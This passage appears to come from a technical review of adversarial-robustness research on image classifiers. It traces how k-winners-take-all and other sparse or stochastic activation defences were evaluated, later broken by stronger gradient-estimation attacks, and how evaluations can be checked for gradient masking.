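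Training slowed down at sparsity ratios (γ) of 0.2 or below. Fewer active units make a smaller and less expressive network, and each picture activates a different part of it. Xiao and colleagues therefore lowered γ gradually. To reach γ = 0.1 with ordinary training, they trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) at γ = 0.2, then reduced γ by 0.005 every two epochs, which took another 40 epochs. Networks trained this way were more accurate on clean and attacked pictures than networks trained at the final ratio from the start.

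Makhzani and Frey had used a similar schedule, lowering k from 100 to 15 over the first half of training. When k was 15 from the start, a few units won early, received all the training and kept winning, while the others never learned anything.

### Results under white-box attack

Xiao and colleagues tested the defence mainly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a ResNet-18. They compared k-WTA with ReLU under ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training: the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and free adversarial training, a faster variant. The perturbation budgets in the ℓ∞ norm were 0.031 and 0.047 of the pixel range (about 8/255 and 12/255).

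Xiao and colleagues tested each network against four white-box attacks: PGD with 40 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool, and the momentum iterative method, which resembles PGD but carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. A fifth attack transferred PGD examples from a separate network, a VGG-19. The robust accuracy in the table is the lowest they report across the attacks.

| Training | Activation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
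|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 4.2% | 93.8% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 92.6% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 84.2% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% | 82.4% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
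| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% | 84.7% | 47.4% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 80.4% | 51.5% | 85.4% | 54.5% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 76.6% | 55.0% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| Free adversarial | ReLU | 82.6% | 41.6% | 85.9% | 40.8% |
| Free adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 82.8% | 46.7% | 86.8% | 54.3% |
| Free adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.4% | 49.1% | 85.5% | 57.7% |

Two of the reported robust accuracies are slightly too high, because the momentum method left a lower accuracy than the reported minimum. It reduced accuracy to 3.9% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and γ = 0.2, and to 39.9% on SVHN with free adversarial training and ReLU.

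k-WTA had the higher robust accuracy in every comparison with ReLU. On its own it was a weak defence, since the best ordinarily trained network got only 13.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 43.6% for a ReLU network with adversarial training. Combined with PGD adversarial training, k-WTA at γ = 0.1 raised the figure to 50.7%, a gain of 7.1 points, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Xiao and colleagues say the method comes "almost for free". That fits γ = 0.2 better, where clean accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points and rose slightly with TRADES and free adversarial training.

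The attacks' results also varied much more on k-WTA networks. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU network with PGD adversarial training, the four white-box attacks left accuracies between 43.6% and 46.8%. With k-WTA at γ = 0.1, the range was 50.7% to 70.4%. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack were about as effective as PGD on the ReLU network but far less effective on the k-WTA network. This spread suggests that some attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed, and PGD may have missed some too. The attack settings were also modest, with at most 20 iterations for each stage of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

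With PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, k-WTA at γ = 0.1 also raised robust accuracy on other architectures, from 46.3% to 52.4% on a DenseNet-121 and from 43.1% to 50.4% on a wide ResNet. At the same sparsity, LWTA had lower clean and robust accuracy than k-WTA. On the ResNet-18, LWTA reached 71.4% clean accuracy and 46.6% robust accuracy.

On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, a k-WTA network with standard training reached 62.2% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for ReLU. With PGD adversarial training the difference was small, with 96.4% for k-WTA and 95.0% for ReLU.

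### Transfer attacks

Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defences based on gradient masking had failed. The usual sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack outperforms white-box ones, so they tested transfer attacks between pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. When both networks in a pair were of the same type, they were trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the accuracy of the network under attack, with γ = 0.1 for k-WTA.

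| Network under attack | Examples from ReLU | Examples from k-WTA | Examples from ReLU with adversarial training | Examples from k-WTA with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 84.7% |
| k-WTA | 61.2% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 86.4% |
| ReLU with adversarial training | 62.7% | 80.9% | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 79.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% |

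The white-box attacks did better than any of these. They cut the ordinary k-WTA network's accuracy to 13.1%, while the best transfer attack left it at 61.2%. For the adversarially trained k-WTA network, the figures were 50.7% and 67.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their networks don't show the usual sign of gradient masking.

Adversarial examples made on one ordinary k-WTA network usually failed to fool another. PGD fooled the network it attacked on most pictures, but an independently trained copy classified 71.2% of the resulting examples correctly, compared with 4.8% for ReLU. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples of k-WTA and ReLU networks tend to be "disjoint". Another possibility is that PGD mostly found jumps specific to one network's weights, and a second k-WTA network has its jumps elsewhere.

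Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ReLU network still lowered the k-WTA network's accuracy from 89.3% to 61.2%. So for more than a quarter of the test pictures, an attacker could find adversarial examples within the budget without any gradient from the k-WTA network.

k-WTA's advantage over ReLU also shrank with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, against adversarial examples from the VGG-19, ordinarily trained networks were 62.6% accurate with k-WTA at γ = 0.1 and 18.9% accurate with ReLU. With PGD adversarial training, the figures were 73.4% and 71.0%. With free adversarial training, ReLU was slightly ahead, at 73.4% to 72.3%.

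Mahmood and colleagues describe the transfer test as weak because the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. They point out that Xiao and colleagues did not consider a black-box attacker who has all the training data and can query the network. Xiao and colleagues mention repeated-query attacks but dismiss them as less effective than gradient-based white-box attacks. That was a reasonable summary of results on ordinary networks, but k-WTA is meant to make gradients useless, so query attacks should have been among the first attacks tried.

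### Choosing the sparsity ratio

To find the best ratio γ, Xiao and colleagues started three architectures at γ = 0.2, lowered γ step by step, and ran 20-step PGD on each version. As γ fell to about 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy rose. Below that, both fell sharply.

They explain the peak by two opposing effects. A smaller γ makes each jump larger, which hinders the attack. But by the first theorem, if the layer's width is fixed, a smaller γ also means that a longer sideways step is needed to guarantee a change of winners. The linear regions may therefore be larger, so the attacker's gradients would hold over a greater distance. The fall in clean accuracy must also account for some of the drop, since a picture the network mislabels before an attack also counts as an error under attack.

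Xiao and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images, along the gradient and along a random direction. The surface was smooth for ReLU and jagged for k-WTA, more so at smaller γ. Adversarial training reduced the range of the loss but left the surface just as jagged.

### The argument against a smooth substitute

Athalye and colleagues had broken several earlier defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses a smooth stand-in only when calculating gradients. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, the attacker can calculate the gradient as though the rounding did nothing. Chen and colleagues later used a smooth stand-in in the same way to attack their own rejection defence.

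Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons why this wouldn't work against k-WTA. First, they knew of no smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network. Second, even if one existed for the activation function, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up so quickly that any attack based on estimated gradients would fail. The conference version, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), keeps only the first reason.

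The first reason is only that nobody had found a substitute yet. The second is a real difficulty, since a small error in an early layer can change the winners in later ones, but it applies only to an attacker who approximates the network layer by layer. An attacker can also treat the network as a single function and estimate from its outputs how the loss changes on average around a picture. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of averaging to break the defence in 2020.

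## Why k-winners-take-all failed under stronger attacks, 2020

Several defences before k-WTA had also relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA for their 2020 study because it masks gradients on purpose, while many defences do so by accident. If k-WTA had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw.

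### Obfuscated gradients

A network can learn misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for a different case, in which the masking follows from the way someone built the defence. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
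- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow enormously as they pass through a very long calculation, for example when a defence runs an optimisation on every input before classifying it.

BPDA uses smooth stand-ins to deal with shattered gradients, and expectation over transformation deals with stochastic ones. For the third kind, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of new variables, chosen so that the long calculation leaves the input unchanged and can be skipped.

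Gradient masking can also occur in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), two networks trained on voting data often gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Limited numerical precision then reduced their gradients to zero, which made the networks look more robust than they were.

### Stochastic activation pruning

The closest precedent for k-WTA was stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. SAP also favours a layer's largest activations, but it selects activations at random, and a defender can add it to an already trained network.

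For a layer with activations h₁, …, h_m, SAP makes r random draws with replacement. Each draw picks activation j with probability p_j = |h_j| / Σ|h_k|. Activations picked at least once survive, and SAP sets the others to zero. The probability of surviving is therefore

q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)^r.

SAP divides each survivor by its q_j, so that every activation keeps its original value on average. Dhillon and colleagues got the best results with r equal to the width of the layer. For a layer with the four activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, that means four draws:

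| Activation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with 4 draws | 87% | 76% | 59% | 34% |
| Chance of surviving with 8 draws | 98% | 94% | 83% | 57% |

On CIFAR-10, SAP raised a ResNet-20's accuracy under attack by 12 to 16 percentage points for perturbations of 1, 2 and 4 levels out of 255, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 6.5 points. Most of these tests used the one-step fast gradient sign method, with the gradient averaged over SAP's random choices.

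Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP over many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, and reported 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). But Carlini had re-implemented the defence incorrectly for that study, as he and Dhillon later explained in a joint correction (Dhillon and Carlini (2020), *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*). SAP should average its output over many random runs, and his version used only one. To get the published clean accuracy of about 83%, he had to double the number of draws, which prunes much less (second row of the table), so the attack had faced a weakened defence.

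Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made on the original network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign of gradient masking and switched to BPDA. They ran the network with SAP but calculated gradients as though nothing had been pruned, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

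SAP failed, but to a different attack from the one that first seemed to break it. The successful attack used a version of the same network without the defence. k-WTA has no such version because its weights are trained with the activation in place. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't help an attacker either, because a k-WTA network always gives the same output for the same picture.

### What the original tests missed

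Xiao and colleagues had argued that k-WTA did not rely on gradient masking, because transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones. But the success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the two networks are, and networks trained from different starting weights can represent images very differently. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. They were therefore unlikely to refute the claims for k-WTA at γ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which were 13.1% with ordinary training and about 50% with adversarial training.

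The white-box attacks had problems too. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for a small ℓ2 change, which can still exceed an ℓ∞ budget at some pixels. PGD ran for only 40 steps from a single starting point, although Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

The first, obvious improvement to the attack was to run PGD for 400 steps on the released ResNet-18 networks, with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The loss fluctuated wildly with no reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

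To see why, they plotted the correct class's lead over the next-highest class as they perturbed an image in a random direction. Over a change of only 0.1% in the input, the lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant for a short distance and then jumped to another level. A single PGD step crosses many of these plateaus, but the gradient describes only the first.

### Measuring the slope over a longer distance

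A staircase shows how an attacker can get round this. Take the function

L(x) = 0.01 · ⌊100x⌋,

which rounds x down to two decimal places. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so an attacker who relies on derivatives learns nothing. But L(0.55) − L(0.45) = 0.10, and dividing by the distance of 0.10 gives a slope of 1, which correctly describes the staircase as a whole.

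The estimated slope is reliable only when the two points are far enough apart to cover many jumps. With points 0.002 apart, the estimate is 0 between 0.454 and 0.456, where there is no jump, but 0.01 / 0.002 = 5 between 0.449 and 0.451, where there is a jump of 0.01.

A picture has thousands of input values, so the attacker measures differences in many random directions and combines them. The usual estimator draws M/2 random perturbations δⱼ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and computes

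g(x) = (1 / Mσ²) · Σ [L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ)] · δⱼ.

Each pair of points shows whether moving along δⱼ raises or lowers the loss, and by how much. The sum therefore points in the direction that raises the loss on average around x. The method works on any function that has a trend over longer distances, however jagged it is close up. A k-WTA network that classifies ordinary pictures well must have such trends, because its output has to change between classes as the picture's content changes.

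Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations at each step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, which is about 3% of the pixel range and about thirty times the full width of their plot. After 100 steps, the attack had cut robust accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Their description leaves some doubt about which gradient estimator they used. The text proposes a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences, as above, but the printed formula averages the network's own gradients at the points x + δ and x − δ. On the staircase, that average would be zero however many points the attacker used, because every derivative is zero. A k-WTA network does slope between its jumps, so averaging its gradients could reveal something, but it would still leave out the jumps.

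They probably used finite differences. The printed formula pairs opposite perturbations and divides by σ, which makes sense for differences in loss but serves no purpose in an average of gradients. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) identifies the attack as NES (natural evolution strategies), a method that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack-testing library SecML-Torch, also implements it with finite differences. But Mahmood and colleagues describe it only as a special averaging technique for estimating the gradient.

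An attacker using finite differences needs only the network's class scores, not its weights, but at 20,000 evaluations a step, 100 steps take two million evaluations per picture. Each step needs so many because each pair of points measures the slope along only one direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. Even on a perfectly linear function, an estimate from 10,000 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 pairs, it would be about 0.18.

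### Why adversarial training got worse

The result for the adversarially trained network is more damaging, because it shows that replacing ReLU with k-WTA removed almost all of the protection that adversarial training normally gives. In the tests of Xiao and colleagues, the same architecture with ReLU and the same training method had kept 43.6% robust accuracy. A stronger attack might lower that figure somewhat, but adversarial training with PGD has generally remained effective. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way, it still classified 47% of pictures correctly.

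Adversarial training only teaches a network to resist the examples it sees. On a k-WTA network, PGD mostly wanders between plateaus in the loss, so many of its examples are little more effective than images with random noise. The network learns to classify these correctly but isn't trained on the much more harmful perturbations that PGD misses. Testing the network with PGD afterwards hides this weakness, because PGD has the same trouble finding those perturbations during the test.

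The same thing had happened with thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences in the 2018 study. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. This prevents ordinary gradient steps, so the designers built a special attack for encoded inputs and trained the network against it. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% by using a smooth stand-in for the encoding, well below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. Transferred examples had already lowered accuracy to 67% in the original results, which was a warning sign.

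Weak training examples may only partly explain why k-WTA failed. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps could also create adversarial examples in places where an ordinary network would be confidently right. The two effects are hard to separate, because jumps large enough to change the label also interfere with PGD during training. Training against the stronger attack would help to separate them, but it isn't practical, because at two million evaluations per picture, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take 100 billion evaluations.

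### How to test a discontinuous defence

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later showed which parts of the original evaluation had failed. They repeated it on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 and then corrected the attack. They also tried AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based on gaps between logits. They then ran each attack on ten pictures with no limit on the size of the change.

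| Attack on k-WTA | Robust accuracy | Failures with unlimited changes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as in the original evaluation | 67% | 4 of 10 |
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 35% | 2 of 10 |
| AutoPGD with the logit-based loss | 28% | 4 of 10 |
| Corrected attack, averaging over 2,000 noisy points | 9% | 2 of 10 |

Part of the error arose because the PGD implementation returned the last picture it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. This rarely matters on a smooth loss, but on a jagged one the attack can find an adversarial example and lose it at the next step. This happened on 23 of the 100 pictures, so keeping the best picture would alone have lowered the 67% to 44%. Pintor and colleagues found the same flaw in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In a five-picture demonstration by SecML-Torch, a k-WTA network's robust accuracy was 100% under a PGD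 attack that returned the last picture and 60% under one that kept the best. It fell to 20% when the attack also estimated gradients from the surrounding area.

The last column of the table is a useful check for any defence. If an attacker can change a picture without limit, adversarial examples certainly exist, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. An attack that still fails is not searching properly, so its results at 8/255 can't be trusted. Even the corrected attack had problems by this standard, so the 9% is probably still too high.

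Before running a full attack, a defender can check whether the loss changes sharply near each picture. Pintor and colleagues measured the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of each picture and raised a warning if it differed from the loss at the original picture by 10% or more on average. All ten pictures they checked on a k-WTA network triggered the warning. A warning means the defender should use an attack that averages over an area, but the absence of one doesn't show that a defence is robust.

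Running several standard attacks can still overestimate a network's robustness. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, combines the two AutoPGD attacks with another gradient attack and the gradient-free Square Attack. Yao and colleagues found that it cut an adversarially trained k-WTA network's robust accuracy to 5.4% at 8/255. In another test, at 4/255, it left robust accuracy at 64.9%. They also wrote a program that searches for a suitable combination of attacks, losses and settings. When each attack was limited to three seconds per picture, the program lowered the 64.9% only to 63.6%. With 30 seconds, it reached 17.7%, so most of the apparent robustness had come from stopping the attacks too early.

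The defender can also plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that does this by turning the defended network into a two-class classifier with at least one adversarial example within the budget for every test picture. For one published defence, the original attack found an example only 4% of the time. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because some poor attacks also pass.

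The mistake with SAP showed that attack code also needs checking. Dhillon and Carlini could trace that mistake only because both research groups had released their code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports a different kind of error in an attack on a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions. The attack was supposed to keep changes within 8/255, but its code allowed changes of up to 160/255.

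## Sparse activations after k-winners-take-all, 2020 to 2026

Tramèr and colleagues defeated a network whose active units changed with almost every small movement of the input. A sparse network's inactive units can instead stay at zero for every input within the perturbation budget, in which case they pass none of the attacker's change to the next layer. The network then responds like a smaller one, and researchers can calculate a limit on its sensitivity. This limit doesn't depend on hiding gradients, so it also holds against gradient-free attacks.

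### Why a gap keeps inactive units inactive

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a simple model. Sparse coding approximates an input as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. The code z lists the weights, and the encoder chooses it to minimise

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The columns of D are the atoms, each of length one. The first term measures how badly the atoms reproduce the input. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A linear classifier then computes the class scores from the code.

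At the minimum, the absolute inner product of the residual x − Dz with each atom is exactly λ if the atom is active and at most λ if it is inactive. An atom whose value is far below λ is therefore far from becoming active. The encoder gap τ measures this margin as the difference between λ and the largest value that remains after excluding the s atoms with the largest values, which include all the active ones.

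A perturbation of ℓ2 length ν can shift an atom's inner product in two ways. It contributes up to ν directly, and it also changes the reconstruction Dz, which Sulam and colleagues prove moves by at most ν. The total shift is at most 2ν, so if τ is larger than that, only the s atoms set aside can be active after the perturbation. The code then moves by at most ν/√(1 − η). Here η is 0 if any s atoms are at right angles to each other, and approaches 1 as some of them become redundant. The label can't change as long as

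ν ≤ min{ τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c },

where ρ is the predicted class's lead and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. With τ = 0.12, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.36 and c = 2, the two limits are 0.06 and 0.20, so the guarantee holds up to 0.06.

Calculating η exactly is usually infeasible, so Sulam and colleagues bound it using the inner products between atoms. In their synthetic data, no two atoms had an inner product above 0.054, but with s = 15 the simplest such bound on η is still 14 × 0.054 ≈ 0.76, which halves the second limit. In that experiment, PGD changed no labels within the guaranteed distance.

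The MNIST experiments used models with 256 atoms. The gap can't exceed λ, so the guaranteed distance was at most 0.10 for λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for λ = 0.3. The theory limits a whole input to length one. On 200 test digits, the share that the model classified correctly with a guarantee was comparable to the share for randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Randomised smoothing needs many passes through the model and has a small chance of giving a false guarantee, while the sparse-coding guarantee takes little computation and is certain. However, the sparse-coding guarantee applies only to this one kind of model, and raising λ to widen the gap makes the code cruder.

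### The same idea in ReLU networks

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) extended the argument to ordinary ReLU networks in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*. A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b is inactive when w·t + b is zero or negative, where t is the layer's input. An inactive unit turns on only if t moves by at least |w·t + b| / ‖w‖₂.

A guarantee that requires every inactive unit to stay inactive would often be useless, because one unit may be just below zero. Muthukumar and Sulam therefore choose how many of the most strongly inactive units to rely on. The made-up example below has one hidden layer with four inactive units, which are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01 away from switching on. The predicted class leads by 1.8, and the final layer's weight matrix has norm 1. The guaranteed distance is the smaller of the switching distance and the lead divided by twice the sensitivity.

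| Units relied on to stay at zero | Distance to the first switch | Sensitivity of the remaining layer | Limit set by the lead | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The three most inactive | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the fourth unit may still switch on, so the smaller network remains non-linear. In deeper networks, each layer can amplify the change before it reaches the next, so the calculation divides each layer's switching distance by the largest possible amplification in the layers before it.

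In typical settings, the sensitivity bound was two to three times lower than one that ignored sparsity. Muthukumar and Sulam calculated guarantees for fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. When training also pushed the weight vectors in each layer closer to perpendicular, their method gave guarantees for more MNIST images than two earlier methods, and was among the best on SVHN. Without that training term, one of the earlier methods did better. They left convolutional networks, the usual choice for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to future work.

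Neither paper covers k-WTA, but the same reasoning applies to it too. If no weight vector in a layer is longer than W, a perturbation of length ν changes each value by at most Wν. So if the smallest winner exceeds the largest loser by more than 2Wν, the winners stay the same and the layer stays linear.

The gaps between winners and losers in the k-WTA experiments were far too small to keep the same values winning under small perturbations. Suppose the 65,536 values in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 follow a normal distribution and the layer keeps the top tenth. The smallest winner exceeds the largest loser by only about 0.00009 standard deviations on average. With random weights, a random perturbation about a thousandth as long as an 8/255 limit allows would typically swap them. Xiao and colleagues wanted such swaps because they make gradients less useful to an attacker. Networks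 with large gaps have gradients that remain accurate nearby, so any protection comes from their limited sensitivity to perturbations.

### Winners drawn at random

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) made the largest claim for sparse activations since 2020 in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*. They modified local winner-take-all (LWTA), which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a layer. Their network instead picks each block's winner at random, using the softmax of the block's values as probabilities. In a block with values 2.0 and 1.0, the first unit wins 73% of the time and passes on 2.0. Otherwise the second unit passes on 1.0. The same image can therefore activate different units each time the network processes it.

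The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty that pulls the winning probabilities towards equality. Panousis and colleagues combined this with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using wide ResNets of three widths. A prediction could be averaged over several runs, but Panousis and colleagues used only one. The table gives their results at 8/255. The last column gives the lower of two results from AutoPGD attacks that used a form of expectation over transformation, averaging 20 gradients at each step.

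| Width factor | Clean, ReLU / random LWTA | 20-step PGD, ReLU / random LWTA | AutoAttack, random LWTA | AutoPGD with averaging, random LWTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% / 87.0% | 49.2% / 81.9% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 84.0% / 91.9% | 54.4% / 83.4% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 85.4% / 92.3% | 55.8% / 84.3% | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The best competing defence in their AutoAttack comparison had a robust accuracy of 65.9% and was trained with extra data. A gain of almost 17 points from a new activation function would be remarkable, but the tests don't rule out gradient masking.

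Averaging over 20 draws accounts for some of the randomness, but the winning probabilities also depend on the image. If an attack holds the drawn winners fixed while it calculates each gradient, the average gradient omits how changing the image would change those probabilities. Panousis and colleagues trained with a smooth approximation that includes this effect, but they don't specify whether the attacks also used it.

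AutoAttack's standard version includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but that attack isn't well suited to random networks, because a lucky draw can make a useless change look good. Its version for random defences averages gradients but omits Square Attack, so neither version combines averaging with a gradient-free search. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack also decides whether an example has succeeded from a single run of the network. They changed it to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one that gave the lowest accuracy. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 points on a different kind of random defence, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model.

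AutoAttack had also overestimated the robustness of k-WTA, which involves no randomness. An older results list on the project page that Liu and colleagues adapted gives a k-WTA DenseNet-121 a robust accuracy of 18.5%. That is well below what k-WTA's designers had reported, but far above the accuracy of a k-WTA ResNet-18 under an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that averaged over a region around each image. Nobody seems to have tried a similar attack on the random LWTA networks.

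An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), credits much of the improvement to drawing winners at random instead of always choosing the largest. As PGD progressed, a ReLU network's logits changed gradually, while the new network's moved erratically. The paper presents this erratic movement as a sign of robustness, but it would also occur if PGD had no reliable gradient to follow.

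Work on other random defences gives reason for caution:

- *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studied defences that choose one of several networks at random for each prediction. PGD adapted to the randomness made them look robust, but an attack designed for such ensembles showed that they were more vulnerable than a single network with ordinary adversarial training.
- *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) found that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

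No one appears to have independently evaluated the random LWTA networks. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the results, but Chatzis and Theodoridis co-wrote it. The 79.0% is therefore an upper bound on the networks' robust accuracy, and it does not appear to have been seriously tested with stronger attacks.

### Spiking networks

Most of the recent claims concern spiking neural networks, which are sparse by design. Each unit keeps a running total of its inputs over several time steps, called the membrane potential. It sends a 1 when the potential passes a threshold and nothing otherwise. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so training uses a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute that is largest near the threshold. Attackers usually use the same substitute, and if it produces weak attacks, the network can look more robust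 than it is.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies networks whose layers learn from their own signals instead of an error passed back through the whole network. Some versions of local learning use random matrices, and the paper shows that these contribute to an apparent robustness. An attack that combined two ways of calculating gradients reduced accuracy more than either did alone.

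*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one spiking architecture, without any defence, was about as robust as several leading defences. It attributes this to sparse gradients, and finds that greater robustness came with lower accuracy on clean inputs. To rule out gradient masking, the paper checked the size of the gradients and how many were zero. But a gradient of normal size can still point in the wrong direction, so a gradient-free attack would be a more direct check.

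Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to create gaps deliberately. During training, they penalised every unit whose potential V came within a margin δ of the threshold V_th, by the amount

max(0, δ − |V − V_th|).

They also added random noise to the potentials, so that a small change in potential alters the probability of firing instead of always flipping the output. Their theorem on flipping is about random disturbances. If the disturbance has standard deviation σ, a unit 2σ from its threshold flips about 2% of the time.

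An attacker can shift a potential much further than random noise of the same size can, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. If a potential is the sum of 1,000 inputs with equal-sized weights, and an attacker can move each input by one standard deviation of its noise, the attacker can shift the potential by about 32 standard deviations of the noisy sum. A gap that makes random flips rare may therefore be far too small to stop an attack.

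Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the effect of an attack, but they apply it using surrogate gradients. Moving potentials away from the threshold shrinks these gradients whether or not it removes adversarial examples, so the method could work partly by masking the gradients. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Gap penalty and noise | Clean | One-step attack | 7-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
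|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | No | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial with a sensitivity penalty | No | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial with a sensitivity penalty | Yes | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

With ordinary training, the large gain against the one-step attack almost disappeared after 40 steps of PGD. With adversarial training, the gains lasted better, but accuracy was still falling between 7 and 40 steps. The main tests used only gradient-based attacks, the most adaptive of which averaged three gradients at each step to allow for the noise. With 40 steps of AutoPGD on CIFAR-100, this attack left 7.5% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for adversarial training alone and 7.2% for an earlier method that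 makes gradients sparser.

Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-100, using adversarial training with the sensitivity penalty. The gap penalty alone lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%, and clean accuracy from 67.8% to 61.4%. Noise alone raised accuracy under attack to 9.1%, and using both raised it only to 9.3%.

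## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification, 2021 to 2022

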